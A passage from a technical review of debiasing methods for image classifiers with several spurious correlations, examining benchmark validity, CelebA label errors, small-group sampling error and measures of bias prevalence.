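LfF's errors follow a similar pattern on faces and digits but are much milder on faces. On faces, it almost completely removed the stronger bias, gender, with accuracy of 79.8% on GG and 80.2% where only gender conflicts. Accuracy was still eight points lower where only age conflicts. On digits, it also corrected for the stronger colour bias, but the weaker one then caused almost total failure.

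The three benchmarks differ in more than their images:

| | Faces | Cars | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Training images in CC | 150 | 20 | about 30 |
| Guiding share for each bias | 95% and 95% | 95% and 95% | 99% and 95% |
| Network | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | three-layer network |
| Starting point | pretrained on ImageNet | pretrained on ImageNet | presumably random |
| Data for choosing settings | validation set | validation set | test set |

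Faces and cars are more similar to each other than to the digits, which could explain why their rankings agree. Nobody has tested which of the differences matters by training the small network on faces or giving the digits two equally strong biases.

On digits, Kim and colleagues followed earlier work in choosing both the settings and the stopping point by unbiased accuracy on the test set. This probably inflates the scores and may favour some methods over others. GroupDRO does badly once a network has memorized its smallest groups, so it could benefit from stopping at the right moment. That might explain its lead on digits, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

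Kim and colleagues were also testing their own method, and their choice of competitors affects its ranking. They describe its 87.6% on CC in UrbanCars as clearly the best among methods with bias labels. Their scores for ERM, GroupDRO, SUBG and DFR match those in the original UrbanCars paper to the decimal, but their 2024 comparison omits two methods that scored above 87.6% in that paper. Domain-independent training, which used the same two kinds of label, reached 89.4%, and Last Layer Ensemble reached 90.8%.

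With a single bias, the multi-objective method is only slightly better than GroupDRO. Its worst-group accuracy is 91.8% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on the CelebA hair-colour task, against 89.9% and 88.9% for GroupDRO. With multiple biases, its lead on CC is 8.0 points on MultiCelebA and 12.4 on UrbanCars. Comparing the two methods only on single-bias datasets would have greatly underestimated the difference between them.

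### How to tell whether a benchmark is valid

Methods also rank differently across benchmarks with one bias. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods from SubpopBench, a collection of tests for classifiers that fail on particular groups. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on the CelebA hair-colour task, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in varied surroundings. The best method on Waterbirds, DFR, was second worst on NICO++.

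The usual response is to average over all benchmarks. Bell and colleagues object that some of them may not measure the right thing, and they propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** A model trained with ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others, or there is nothing to correct.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
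- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark must rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

The third requirement needs a definition of similarity. How often the attribute and the class occur together is not enough, because a strong correlation is harmless if the network cannot detect the attribute. A model that sees only shades of grey cannot use the colours in Colored MNIST, for example. Bell and colleagues therefore train two models of the same type, one with ERM and one with upweighting, and compare how well they predict the labels of the worst test group:

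$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{its images, upweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{its images, ERM model})}.$$

A high $K$ means the correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty, because discouraging its use helps a lot. A $K$ near zero means upweighting makes little difference. To check the measure, Bell and colleagues altered Waterbirds. $K$ rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. GroupDRO gave almost the same values as upweighting.

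They then measured how quickly agreement between two benchmarks declines as the difference in $K$ grows. A steeper decline means higher convergent validity. The two middle columns below are standard deviations in percentage points.

| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's accuracy over groups | Spread of worst-group accuracy over methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
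| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two but fail the third. Bell and colleagues made Animals vs. Plants as a check, using photographs from Europe and Asia, with region as a bias attribute that networks can hardly detect. It still meets two requirements, which suggests that uneven accuracy and varied scores are weak evidence of a shortcut. The third requirement is stricter, but it relies on $K$ capturing what makes benchmarks similar, and each value depends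 on only a handful of comparisons.

Bell and colleagues advise anyone with a new dataset to compute its $K$, find the valid benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. They tried this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. On five of the eight, the method chosen this way matched or beat the worst-group accuracy of both the method that did best on average over all benchmarks and the one that did best on average over the valid ones.

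However, following this advice improves worst-group accuracy by an average of only about 0.3 points compared with always using GroupDRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. It does about 0.5 points worse than always using ReSample, the best method over the valid benchmarks, mainly because it loses 7.7 points on MetaShift. ReSample, upweighting, GroupDRO and CRT all did consistently well, so choosing one of them may be safer than choosing the winner on a similar benchmark.

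Two of the tests help show whether results on composited images carry over to real ones. The benchmark closest to the chest X-rays was Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds. Its best method, upweighting, reached 73.95% on the X-rays, about a point below the best score of any method. But the best method differed even between Waterbirds and Citybirds, which have the same $K$ and were built the same way. LISA was best on Waterbirds and upweighting was best on Citybirds, where LISA scored two points lower.

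Bell and colleagues did not compute $K$ for any of the three multi-bias benchmarks, but Kim and colleagues' scores allow a crude substitute, which is the gain in accuracy on CC when upweighting replaces ERM. The gain is 59.7 points on faces, 51.6 on cars and 16.3 on digits. By this measure, faces and cars are similar and digits are different, which matches the method rankings. However, a single number only partly describes a dataset with two biases, because it does not distinguish, for example, a strong gender bias from a strong age bias.

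Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, whether or not it is a valid one. Its gender labels record how annotators perceived each person, with only two options, and Bell and colleagues believe this reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. MultiCelebA uses the same labels.

### Face results from 2025 and 2026

More recent results on faces with several biases come from other selections of CelebA photographs, so they are not comparable with the MultiCelebA scores.

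| | MultiCelebA | BiasEdit's test | GMBM's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | high cheekbones | smiling | gender |
| Biases | gender, age | gender, age | lipstick, heavy makeup |
| Photographs | Kim and colleagues' selection | selection following Sebra | 30% of CelebA held out for testing |
| Main scores | accuracy in each group | worst-group accuracy | accuracy for each bias separately |

BiasEdit, by Seo and colleagues, uses an image editor to change the bias attribute or the target in copies of the training photographs, then trains an ordinary classifier on the originals and the copies. In 2026 it reached 63.4% accuracy in the worst group, against 46.9% for ordinary training, and in-distribution accuracy was almost unchanged at 96.5%. DFA, which mixes the features of different pictures during training, was the best older method in that comparison. It reached 53.8% in the worst group,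 but its in-distribution accuracy fell to 79.6%.

LfF helped much less here than on MultiCelebA, even though the biases are again gender and age. Its worst-group accuracy was 51.1%, only four points above ordinary training, and its in-distribution accuracy fell to 62.2%. The different target may be one reason. Another may be how the settings were chosen. Kim and colleagues chose LfF's settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set, but Seo and colleagues, in their main experiments, chose the final model on validation pictures as biased as the training set. If they did the same here, LfF did not benefit from bias labels.

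*Sebra* (2025), whose protocol Seo and colleagues follow, tests its method on CelebA and UrbanCars. The method's average gap was smaller than those of the other methods without bias labels, but its gap was not always the smallest for each bias. The paper attributes this to the Whac-A-Mole effect in the competing methods.

The same method's accuracy can vary widely with the target. *Echoes* (2023) used three targets from CelebA with several biases. With balanced classes, its worst-group accuracy was 58.7% for smiling, 48.3% for narrow eyes and 35.5% for arched eyebrows. It also reports the highest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compared on UrbanCars, so its advantage was not limited to faces.

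In 2022, Li and colleagues reported that DebiAN brought improvements for both biases. Dwivedi and colleagues tested their method, GMBM, with the same target and biases. GMBM trains a separate network to recognize each bias and adds those networks' features to the main network's during training. It then removes the added features and penalizes any remaining dependence on them. Like Kim and colleagues' method, GMBM needs bias labels for training.

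GMBM raised accuracy from 89.1% to 94.5% on faces that conflict with the lipstick bias, and from 84.7% to 92.0% on faces that conflict with the makeup bias. Ordinary training already did well on both, so there was little room for improvement. Dwivedi and colleagues do not report accuracy on faces that conflict with both biases, the group where failures were largest on the other benchmarks.

The comparison also shows that FairKL, an earlier method, helped on artificial images but did harm on a set of real ones. It raised accuracy from 25.5% to 42.0% on digits with two colour biases of 99% each, but on faces it lowered unbiased accuracy for the lipstick bias from 93.2% to 82.7%. The harm on faces cannot be due simply to the images being real, because FairKL also helped on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The target there was again gender, the biases were sports and kitchen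 objects, and unbiased accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.3% for sports objects.

GMBM was the most accurate method on both faces and digits. Dwivedi and colleagues also measure how much a model exaggerates the association between a class and an attribute, by comparing how often the model predicts the class for pictures with that attribute and how often the class occurs among them. A lower score means less exaggeration. GMBM lowered the score from 1.07 to 0.32 on the digits with 99% biases, but only from 0.37 to 0.35 on faces. Dwivedi and colleagues attribute the small change on faces to makeup being so closely tied to gender that their method cannot fully separate the two.

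## Label errors, hidden correlations and small groups in face data

A script inserts the background in each UrbanCars image, so the background is known. MultiCelebA relies on CelebA's labels for each person's cheekbones, gender and age. CelebA's creators said that a professional labelling company produced those labels, but they did not describe its procedure or estimate its error rate. Later audits found that some of the labels are reliable and others are not, and that MultiCelebA's target label is among the most doubtful.

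### What audits of CelebA found

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labelled 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA photographs for all 40 attributes. They agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 attributes. Another check used 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images in CelebA, which should have the same labels.

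| Attribute | Role in MultiCelebA | Annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicates with different labels (of 5,068) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | target | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Male | first bias | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Young | second bias | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| Mouth slightly open | third bias | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
| Smiling | fourth bias | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |

The last column divides the number of differing pairs by the number that random labels would produce. If a share $p$ of the $N$ pairs' labels are positive, this is

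$$\frac{N_{\text{differ}}}{2p(1-p)N}.$$

Zero means perfect consistency, and one means that the labels might as well be random.

The two annotators disagreed about high cheekbones more than about any other attribute, and at least as often as if they had guessed at random. Yet CelebA's own cheekbone labels match in 93% of the duplicates. The company's labellers probably followed some rule fairly consistently, but the two annotators did not share it. The labels must reflect something visible in the images, because several methods reach about 80% accuracy in every group of MultiCelebA, but it is less clear that this is the shape of the cheekbones.

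The third check estimated error rates, but only for the 12 attributes on which the annotators had nearly always agreed. Two people examined at least 500 photographs with each label value and resolved their disagreements. The mouth was open in 20.9% of the photographs labelled as not having an open mouth, but only 1.6% of the "open" labels were wrong. For gender, 4.2% of the "male" labels and 0.2% of the others were wrong. There are no such figures for high cheekbones, smiling or youth. An earlier, smaller audit, *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020), estimated that CelebA's labels were 85% accurate across all attributes, but described its results as indicators rather than absolute values.

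A network can score well on faulty labels by learning their errors. Wu and colleagues corrected the mouth labels, which raised the share of faces labelled open-mouthed from 48.3% to 63.4%. Networks trained and tested on the original labels were about 94% accurate, although the audit implies that only about 88% of those labels were right. On the corrected test labels, the same networks were 85% to 86% accurate, while networks trained on corrected labels reached about 95%. Maps of the image regions behind the predictions centred on the mouth for networks trained on corrected labels, but not clearly for those trained on the originals.

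In *ProbLog4Fairness*, Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) found that errors in the mouth labels also correlate with other attributes, namely smiling, blurry pictures and high cheekbones. Their method explicitly models how labels go wrong, and it worked much better when that model covered all three attributes than when it covered one. This is a problem for MultiCelebA, because errors in its third bias, the mouth label, correlate with both its target and its fourth bias.

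### Wrong labels in a group of 40

MultiCelebA's CC training group has only 110 old men with high cheekbones and 40 young women with low cheekbones. Nobody knows the error rate of their cheekbone labels, but the audits suggest a range.

| Assumed error rate | Where the figure comes from | Wrong labels among 110 | Wrong labels among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | cheekbone labels of duplicates | 4 | 1 |
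| 15% | average over all attributes in *MAAD-Face* | 17 | 6 |
| 20.9% | "mouth closed" labels | 23 | 8 |

The first rate comes from assuming that each copy of a duplicate is mislabeled independently with probability $e$. The two labels then differ in a fraction $2e(1-e)$ of pairs, so the observed 6.8% gives $e$ = 3.5%. This is probably too low, because the labels still agree when both copies have the same mistake.

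A method that balances the groups gives each of the 40 photographs about 1,100 times as much weight as each of the 44,582 photographs of young women with high cheekbones. Six wrong labels would be negligible in the larger group, but among the 40 they would count as much as about 6,700 ordinary photographs. A wrong age label does limited damage, because the photograph lands in the wrong group but keeps the correct cheekbone label, which is what the model learns to predict. A wrong cheekbone label is more harmful because it puts an ordinary guiding face into CC and trains the model on the wrong answer.

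Label errors can be a larger problem in groups that are rare in the original collection. In MultiCelebA, CC was made small by discarding photographs, which does not in itself raise the error rate. But blond men are already scarce in CelebA, and mislabelled blond women can make up a large part of the group. The hair-colour test set has 180 photographs labelled as blond men and about 2,500 labelled as blond women. If 4.2% of CelebA's "male" labels are wrong, about 3% of the women are labelled "male". At that rate, about 75 of the 180 "blond men" would be women.

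The real number could be much lower. The 4.2% comes from 21 mistakes in 500 photographs, and those mistakes may not have been spread evenly across hair colours. Gender labels also hardly ever differed between duplicates. Still, checking 180 photographs by hand would take little time, and their labels determine most published rankings on this task.

Label errors also limit how well a good classifier can score. If a share $e$ of the test labels are wrong in an unpredictable way, a perfect classifier scores $1-e$. With 15% errors the limit would be 85%, not far above the 82.9% unbiased accuracy of the best method on MultiCelebA, so the methods may be closer to the best possible result than their scores suggest. ERM's 98.2% on GG is compatible with such a limit, because every young woman in that group is labeled "high cheekbones" and every old man "low". A classifier that looked only at gender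 would score 100% there, however many of the labels were wrong.

### Is a smile a shortcut or evidence?

Kim and colleagues treat an open mouth and a smile as biases in the three-bias and four-bias versions of MultiCelebA. The argument for this is that cheekbones are part of the skull and do not move when someone smiles, so a classifier that changes its answer when the same person stops smiling is not measuring bone structure. CelebA also labels smiling as a separate attribute, and the name "high cheekbones" does not refer to facial expression.

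The argument against calling smiling a spurious feature is that it may have influenced the labels. *Out of Spuriousity* defines a spurious feature as one with no causal relationship to the class label. Smiling pushes the cheeks up and makes them more prominent. If the labellers judged prominence from a single photograph, the smile helped to cause the label, and a network that uses it is using evidence for the target.

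*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) measured links between classifiers for different CelebA attributes, on a scale where an attribute's link with itself is 1. Each pair of attributes has two values, one for each direction. The values were 0.90 and 0.04 for smiling and high cheekbones, 0.21 and 0.02 for an open mouth and high cheekbones, and −0.09 and −0.01 for gender and high cheekbones. High cheekbones were therefore linked more strongly to smiling than to gender, but this does not settle whether the smile is part of what the label means or a shortcut the classifier has learned, because a strong link would be expected in either case.

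CelebA groups its photographs by person, so researchers could test this more directly by comparing the cheekbone labels of people who smile in one photograph and not in another. If the label usually changed with the smile, it would be hard to argue that it describes bone structure. No such test appears to have been published.

On balance, smiling is the least convincing of the four biases. The annotators disagreed about high cheekbones, which suggests that the term has no settled meaning in photographs. CelebA's labels are more consistent, so they must follow some visible cue, plausibly the raised cheeks of a smile. An open mouth is a better candidate, since people also open their mouths to speak or sing, and gender is better still. Age is somewhere in between, because faces change shape as people grow older.

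This affects how to interpret the scores. The CCCC group, in which all four biases conflict, presumably contains unsmiling old men labelled "high cheekbones" and smiling young women labelled "low cheekbones". If smiling is evidence of high cheekbones, it is most misleading for these faces, and their labels are most often wrong. Suppose that 90% of smiling faces deserve the label "high cheekbones" and that labellers mislabel 5% of the faces in each class. Of every 1,000 smiling faces, 45 would be labelled "low" by mistake and 95 correctly. Almost a third of the "low" labels on smiling faces would be wrong, although the overall error rate is 5%.

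The published scores drop most sharply when the smile is added. The multi-objective method of Kim and colleagues loses 12.6 points when the open mouth is added to gender and age, and another 26.9 when the smile is added. GroupDRO loses 13.2 and then 31.8 points. If the smile is a shortcut, the multi-objective method's final score of 43.1% reflects a serious bias that training on gender and age labels did not remove. If the smile is evidence, part of that drop is a fault of the test. Comparing the two methods is safer than relying on either score, because both classify the same faces.

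Errors in the mouth labels have the opposite effect. The old men with high cheekbones in the three-bias CCC group are presumably labelled "mouth closed", and about a fifth of those labels are wrong in CelebA as a whole. A classifier that relied only on the mouth would therefore get about a fifth of these men right, when it should get none right.

### Correlates that the benchmark does not count

CelebA has labels for some of the properties that correlate with gender and age, such as make-up and lipstick, but not for others, such as hair length and lighting. *DDB* (2025) notes that blond and non-blond people in the hair-colour task also differ in how often their hair is long or wavy. A network that tells blond women from dark-haired men may therefore be using hair length, which researchers would record as reliance on gender.

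Networks pick up such properties without labels for them. *Out of Spuriousity* trained a network to recognize blond hair, with 95% accuracy on the training data, and examined its internal representations of the photographs. Photographs of non-blond people formed separate regions according to whether the person was young or had a beard, although the network had received neither label. This shows that the information was available to the network, but not how much it affected the predictions.

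*Attention IoU* examined which parts of the face a network uses, by training networks on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 CelebA photographs with outlines of the hair, nose, mouth and other parts. The paper used attention maps, which highlight the regions of a photograph that most affect a prediction. For each photograph, it computed one map for gender and one for another attribute, then scored their overlap from 0 to 1. The paper first tested a related score on Waterbirds, the overlap between the attention map and the bird's outline. That score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 as the share of birds on their usual background rose from 50% to 100%.

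In the face data, lipstick had the highest overlap with gender, at 0.94. The networks detected lipstick using the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. Blond hair and wavy hair are about equally correlated with gender, but blond hair had the higher overlap, 0.72 against 0.65.

The researchers then selected training photographs to weaken the correlation between each hair attribute and gender from −0.5 to −0.1. The overlap with gender decreased for wavy hair but did not change for blond hair. They suspect that a hidden property is related to both blond hair and gender, in which case balancing men and women would not remove the bias. The evidence is indirect, because an attention map shows which regions of an image a network uses but not which features within them. Eyeglasses, for example, had a high overlap with gender, apparently just because both attributes involve the eyes.

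In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) worked without gender labels. They split a network's internal activity into recurring patterns and looked for those that a small correction would add or remove when the network made a mistake. On Waterbirds, the patterns they found had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for other patterns. In the hair-colour task, the average correlation with gender was only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other patterns. Suppressing the patterns they found nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy by up to 10.4 points without retraining.

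The network therefore seems to rely on something harmful that the gender label describes poorly. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also be unable to represent something as complex as gender in a single pattern. In composited bird images, the label matches the shortcut much more closely.

Hidden correlations can also distort measurements of bias. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four collections of real photographs with gender labels that are used to test vision-language models, which process images and text together. They first trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from one isolated feature, using equal numbers of men and women so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

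| Collection | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3 | 51.0 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| FACET | 57.0 | 49.9 | 70.6 | 62.1 |
| MIAP | 57.5 | 51.7 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| PHASE | 68.0 | 60.1 | 81.3 | 66.3 |

A list of the objects in a picture was enough to guess gender correctly in 71% to 81% of cases. Lighting was almost no help in guessing gender, except in PHASE.

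Hirota and colleagues then altered these features slightly and measured bias again. For models that answer questions, bias was the difference between men and women in how often the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Hiding 10% of the objects changed this difference by 41% for one model on FACET and by 49% for another on MIAP. A weak blur of the background changed it by 166% for a third model on COCO-gender. Changes in lighting usually had an effect of less than 10%.

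The percentages exaggerate the effect when the original difference is small. For example, a change from 0.6 to 1.6 points is an increase of 167%. The researchers left out cases where the difference was close to zero, but the largest percentages still call for caution. The results also concern whole scenes, whereas a photograph cropped to the face shows fewer objects and less background, although make-up, hair and jewellery remain.

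### The sampling error of small test groups

Even with perfect labels, a score from a small group is imprecise. If a classifier has accuracy $a$ on a group of $n$ independent test photographs, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 89% on the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between 84% and 94%. The same accuracy on the 9,767 women without blond hair would have a standard error of 0.3 points.

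| Photographs in the group | Standard error at 89% | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| 180 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 9,767 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

On the hair-colour task, the multi-objective method beat GroupDRO by 0.9 points in the worst group. If that group was the blond men, with 180 test photographs, the lead amounts to fewer than two photographs. Both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3 points over training runs, which measures how much the result depends on chance in training. It does not measure sampling error, and more runs would not reduce that error because every run is tested on the same photographs.

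The formula may understate the standard error, because CelebA has about 20 photographs per person. If the 180 photographs showed 36 men five times each, and a classifier always got either all or none of a man's photographs right, the standard error would be 5.2 points. Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise than the formula suggests, since all methods are tested on the same photographs and tend to misclassify the same ones. A paper could use this overlap by reporting how many photographs one method gets right and the other gets wrong.

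The 2024 paper's table of group sizes for MultiCelebA covers only the training data. The CC test group would need about 210 photographs for the multi-objective method's lead of 8.0 points over GroupDRO to equal two standard errors, assuming the two methods' errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues average the accuracies of the two classes, so most of the sampling error comes from the smaller class. With 50 photographs in one class, 500 in the other and 80% accuracy in both, the standard error of the average is 3.0 points. Pooling all 550 photographs would reduce it to 1.7 points. The problem is probably worst for CCCC, since few smiling young women with open mouths are likely to have the label "low cheekbones". If either class had only 20 photographs and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error for that class would be about 11 points.

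### Two values per person, and consent

All of these groups depend on classifying everybody as either male or not and either young or not. *Attention IoU* points out that the "male" label also treats the way people present themselves as proof of their gender identity, and that CelebA's standards for assigning it are unclear. The "young" label has no stated age limit. In BFFHQ, the single-bias face benchmark, a gap between the ages of 29 and 40 separates the two classes, but MultiCelebA has to classify everybody without a known age cutoff. Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about youth in 17% of photographs, so many of the "old" faces in CC could as easily have been in CG. Wu and colleagues also found 797 photographs in which the mouth was not visible, and they proposed a third value for such cases.

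CelebA's creators collected the photographs from the internet and do not own them. They allow only non-commercial research and forbid users from sharing the photographs outside their own organisation. The people in the pictures did not agree to appear in a dataset or to have a stranger judge their age, weight and attractiveness.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and regions. These people consented, were paid and can withdraw their pictures later. They reported their own age and pronouns, so those labels do not depend on a stranger's impression. A benchmark built on FHIBE could set an exact age limit, but its scores would no longer be strictly comparable once people withdrew their pictures.

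Self-reported labels would not solve the other problems in face data. Make-up and hair length would still vary with gender, and someone would still have to judge whether a person has high cheekbones. FHIBE is also small for training with several biases. If its 10,318 photographs followed MultiCelebA's proportions, only about 23 would conflict with both gender and age. It is therefore better suited to use as a test set, with equal numbers of photographs in each group, for classifiers trained on other data.

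## How biased real image collections are

Kim and colleagues discarded about 59% of CelebA's training photographs to give MultiCelebA its proportions, so the benchmark's biases are probably stronger than CelebA's. In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure such differences. They argue that most benchmarks are far more biased than unresampled data, and that several debiasing methods do harm when the bias is mild.

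### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of a bias attribute, such as "man" and "woman" for gender. The *bias magnitude* of a value is the difference between the mix of classes in the whole dataset and the mix among images with that value. Let $y$ be the target, $b$ the bias attribute and $a$ one of its values. The magnitude is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

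$$D(a) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid b=a)}.$$

It is zero when the value carries no information about the class. *Bias prevalence* is the share of images whose value has a magnitude above a chosen threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\,D(a)>\theta} P(b=a).$$

In UrbanCars, for example, half of all the cars are urban, but 95% of those on an urban background are. The magnitude of an urban background is therefore

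$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} \approx 0.83.$$

A country background has the same magnitude. At a threshold of 0.1, every image has a biased background, so prevalence is 1.

Simpler measures can mislead. In the CelebA hair-colour task, 98% of the men are not blond, but that figure alone exaggerates the bias, because 85% of all the people are not blond. Nam and colleagues used a measure based on entropy, which captures how unpredictable the class is. Kuang and colleagues object that two very different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, an attribute value that turned an 80:20 mix of classes into a 20:80 mix would leave the entropy unchanged.

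Images whose value falls below the threshold are *bias-neutral*. Their value hardly predicts the class, so they neither follow nor break a correlation. Most benchmarks have no such images.

At a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 in COCO, the collection of everyday scenes, and 0.15 in COMPAS, against 1 in existing benchmarks. In COCO, they looked at the association between men and skateboards. In COMPAS, a table of scores from a commercial program that estimates how likely convicted people are to reoffend, they looked at the association between race and estimated risk. Because COMPAS contains no images, the only evidence here about photographs comes from one pair of attributes in one collection, which cannot represent real photographs in general.

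### The same measure on faces

MultiCelebA's magnitudes can be calculated from its published group sizes. High cheekbones appear in 73.3% of all photographs, 98.2% of photographs of women and 11.9% of photographs of men. These rates give a magnitude of 0.51 for women and 1.01 for men. The figures for young and old people match those for women and men, respectively, because the designers gave the two biases the same counts.

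The training set of the hair-colour task has 22,880 photographs of blond women, 71,629 of other women, 1,387 of blond men and 66,874 of other men. The bias magnitude is 0.03 for women and 0.18 for men. Only the value for men exceeds the threshold, and men make up 42% of the photographs.

| Training set | Bias attribute | Magnitude of each value | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Color MNIST | left colour | 3.82 | 1 |
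| Multi-Color MNIST | right colour | 2.38 | 1 |
| UrbanCars | background or object | 0.83 | 1 |
| MultiCelebA | gender | women 0.51, men 1.01 | 1 |
| MultiCelebA | age | young 0.51, old 1.01 | 1 |
| CelebA hair colour | gender | women 0.03, men 0.18 | 0.42 |

The digit figures assume that all ten digits are equally common and that the exceptions are spread evenly over the other colours. They are higher partly because there are ten classes instead of two. MultiCelebA's distribution of attributes resembles those of the synthetic benchmarks. Among the two-class datasets, it is close to UrbanCars and far from the hair-colour task, even though both face datasets come from the same collection.

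The prevalence of 0.42 depends on the threshold. It would be 1 at a threshold of 0.02 and 0 at 0.2. But no threshold would make the hair-colour task look more biased than MultiCelebA.

### Why both values are seldom biased

Kuang and colleagues also argue that we should expect low prevalence in real data. Their proof covers a target and a bias attribute with two values each. Both values of the bias attribute can be strongly biased only if each is about as common as the class that goes with it.

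In the hair-colour task, for example, women make up 58% of the photographs and blond people only 15%. Even if every blond person were a woman, only 26% of the women would be blond, and the magnitude for women would rise only from 0.026 to 0.034. In MultiCelebA the shares are similar, at 71% for women and 73% for high cheekbones.

Stronger biases require a closer match. Suppose a class makes up 15% of the images, and a value counts as biased if it raises the probability of its class by at least half the maximum possible. Under the bounds in the proof, a biased value must then occur in 8% to 26% of the images. If the rise has to be at least nine tenths of the maximum, the range narrows to 14% to 16%.

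Matching shares are still not enough if both are very uneven. The next table applies the paper's formula to a class and a value with the same share, with the correlation at 90% of its maximum strength, as in UrbanCars.

| Share of the rarer class and value | Magnitude of the rarer value | Magnitude of the commoner value | Prevalence at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.14 | 1 |
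| 5% | 2.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 2.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A rare value can predict its class well, but its absence adds little information beyond the overall frequencies. This describes skateboards well, since they appear in few pictures, but it does not fit every facial attribute. Even a 90:10 split gives a prevalence of 1, and gender, smiling and an open mouth are all split much more evenly than that in CelebA. In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that heavy makeup and gender in unaltered CelebA form the same pattern as the benchmarks. Real photographs therefore often have low prevalence, but this depends on which two attributes a researcher pairs.

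### Debiasing when there is little bias

Kuang and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST to test methods under milder conditions. In the mildest, each of the ten colours appears with its assigned digit half of the time. In the second, one colour appears with its assigned digit 98% of the time, and the other nine are not tied to any digit. The third is the usual design, with all ten colours appearing with their assigned digits 98% of the time.

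They tested only methods that infer the bias without labels, including LfF and DisEnt. DisEnt, by Lee and colleagues, recombines features from different pictures. The table gives accuracy on conflicting digits, averaged over three runs. DiD (Debias in Destruction) is the remedy that Kuang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Ten colours at 50% | One colour at 98% | Ten colours at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
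| ERM | 91.1 | 85.2 | 48.5 |
| LfF | 68.4 | 58.0 | 65.6 |
| LfF with DiD | 91.0 | 90.5 | 66.9 |
| DisEnt | 73.9 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| DisEnt with DiD | 91.1 | 88.5 | 69.1 |

On the usual design, LfF beat ordinary training (ERM) by 17 points. On the two milder versions it did worse by 23 and 27 points, even on the conflicting digits it should help. With no correlation between colour and digit, LfF reached 70.2% on the test set and ERM reached 94.1%. The pattern was similar on Corrupted CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in which the bias attribute is a type of image damage.

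Kuang and colleagues trace the failure to the way LfF weights its training images. If $\ell_b$ is the loss of the deliberately biased network on an image and $\ell_d$ the loss of the main network, the image gets the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_b}{\ell_b+\ell_d}.$$

In the usual design, the biased network learns the colour and conflicting images get the most weight, as intended. Colour does not help classify neutral images, so when most images are neutral, the biased network also learns the shapes of the digits. Its loss on neutral images then falls, and so does their weight, although they are the best examples for learning the shapes. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that neutral images did get little weight.

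DiD keeps the biased network from learning the target by cutting each of its input pictures into square patches and shuffling them, which destroys the shape of the digit but preserves the colour. The main network still trains on intact pictures. DiD raised LfF's accuracy by 22.6 and 32.6 points on the two milder versions, but by only 1.3 points on the usual design.

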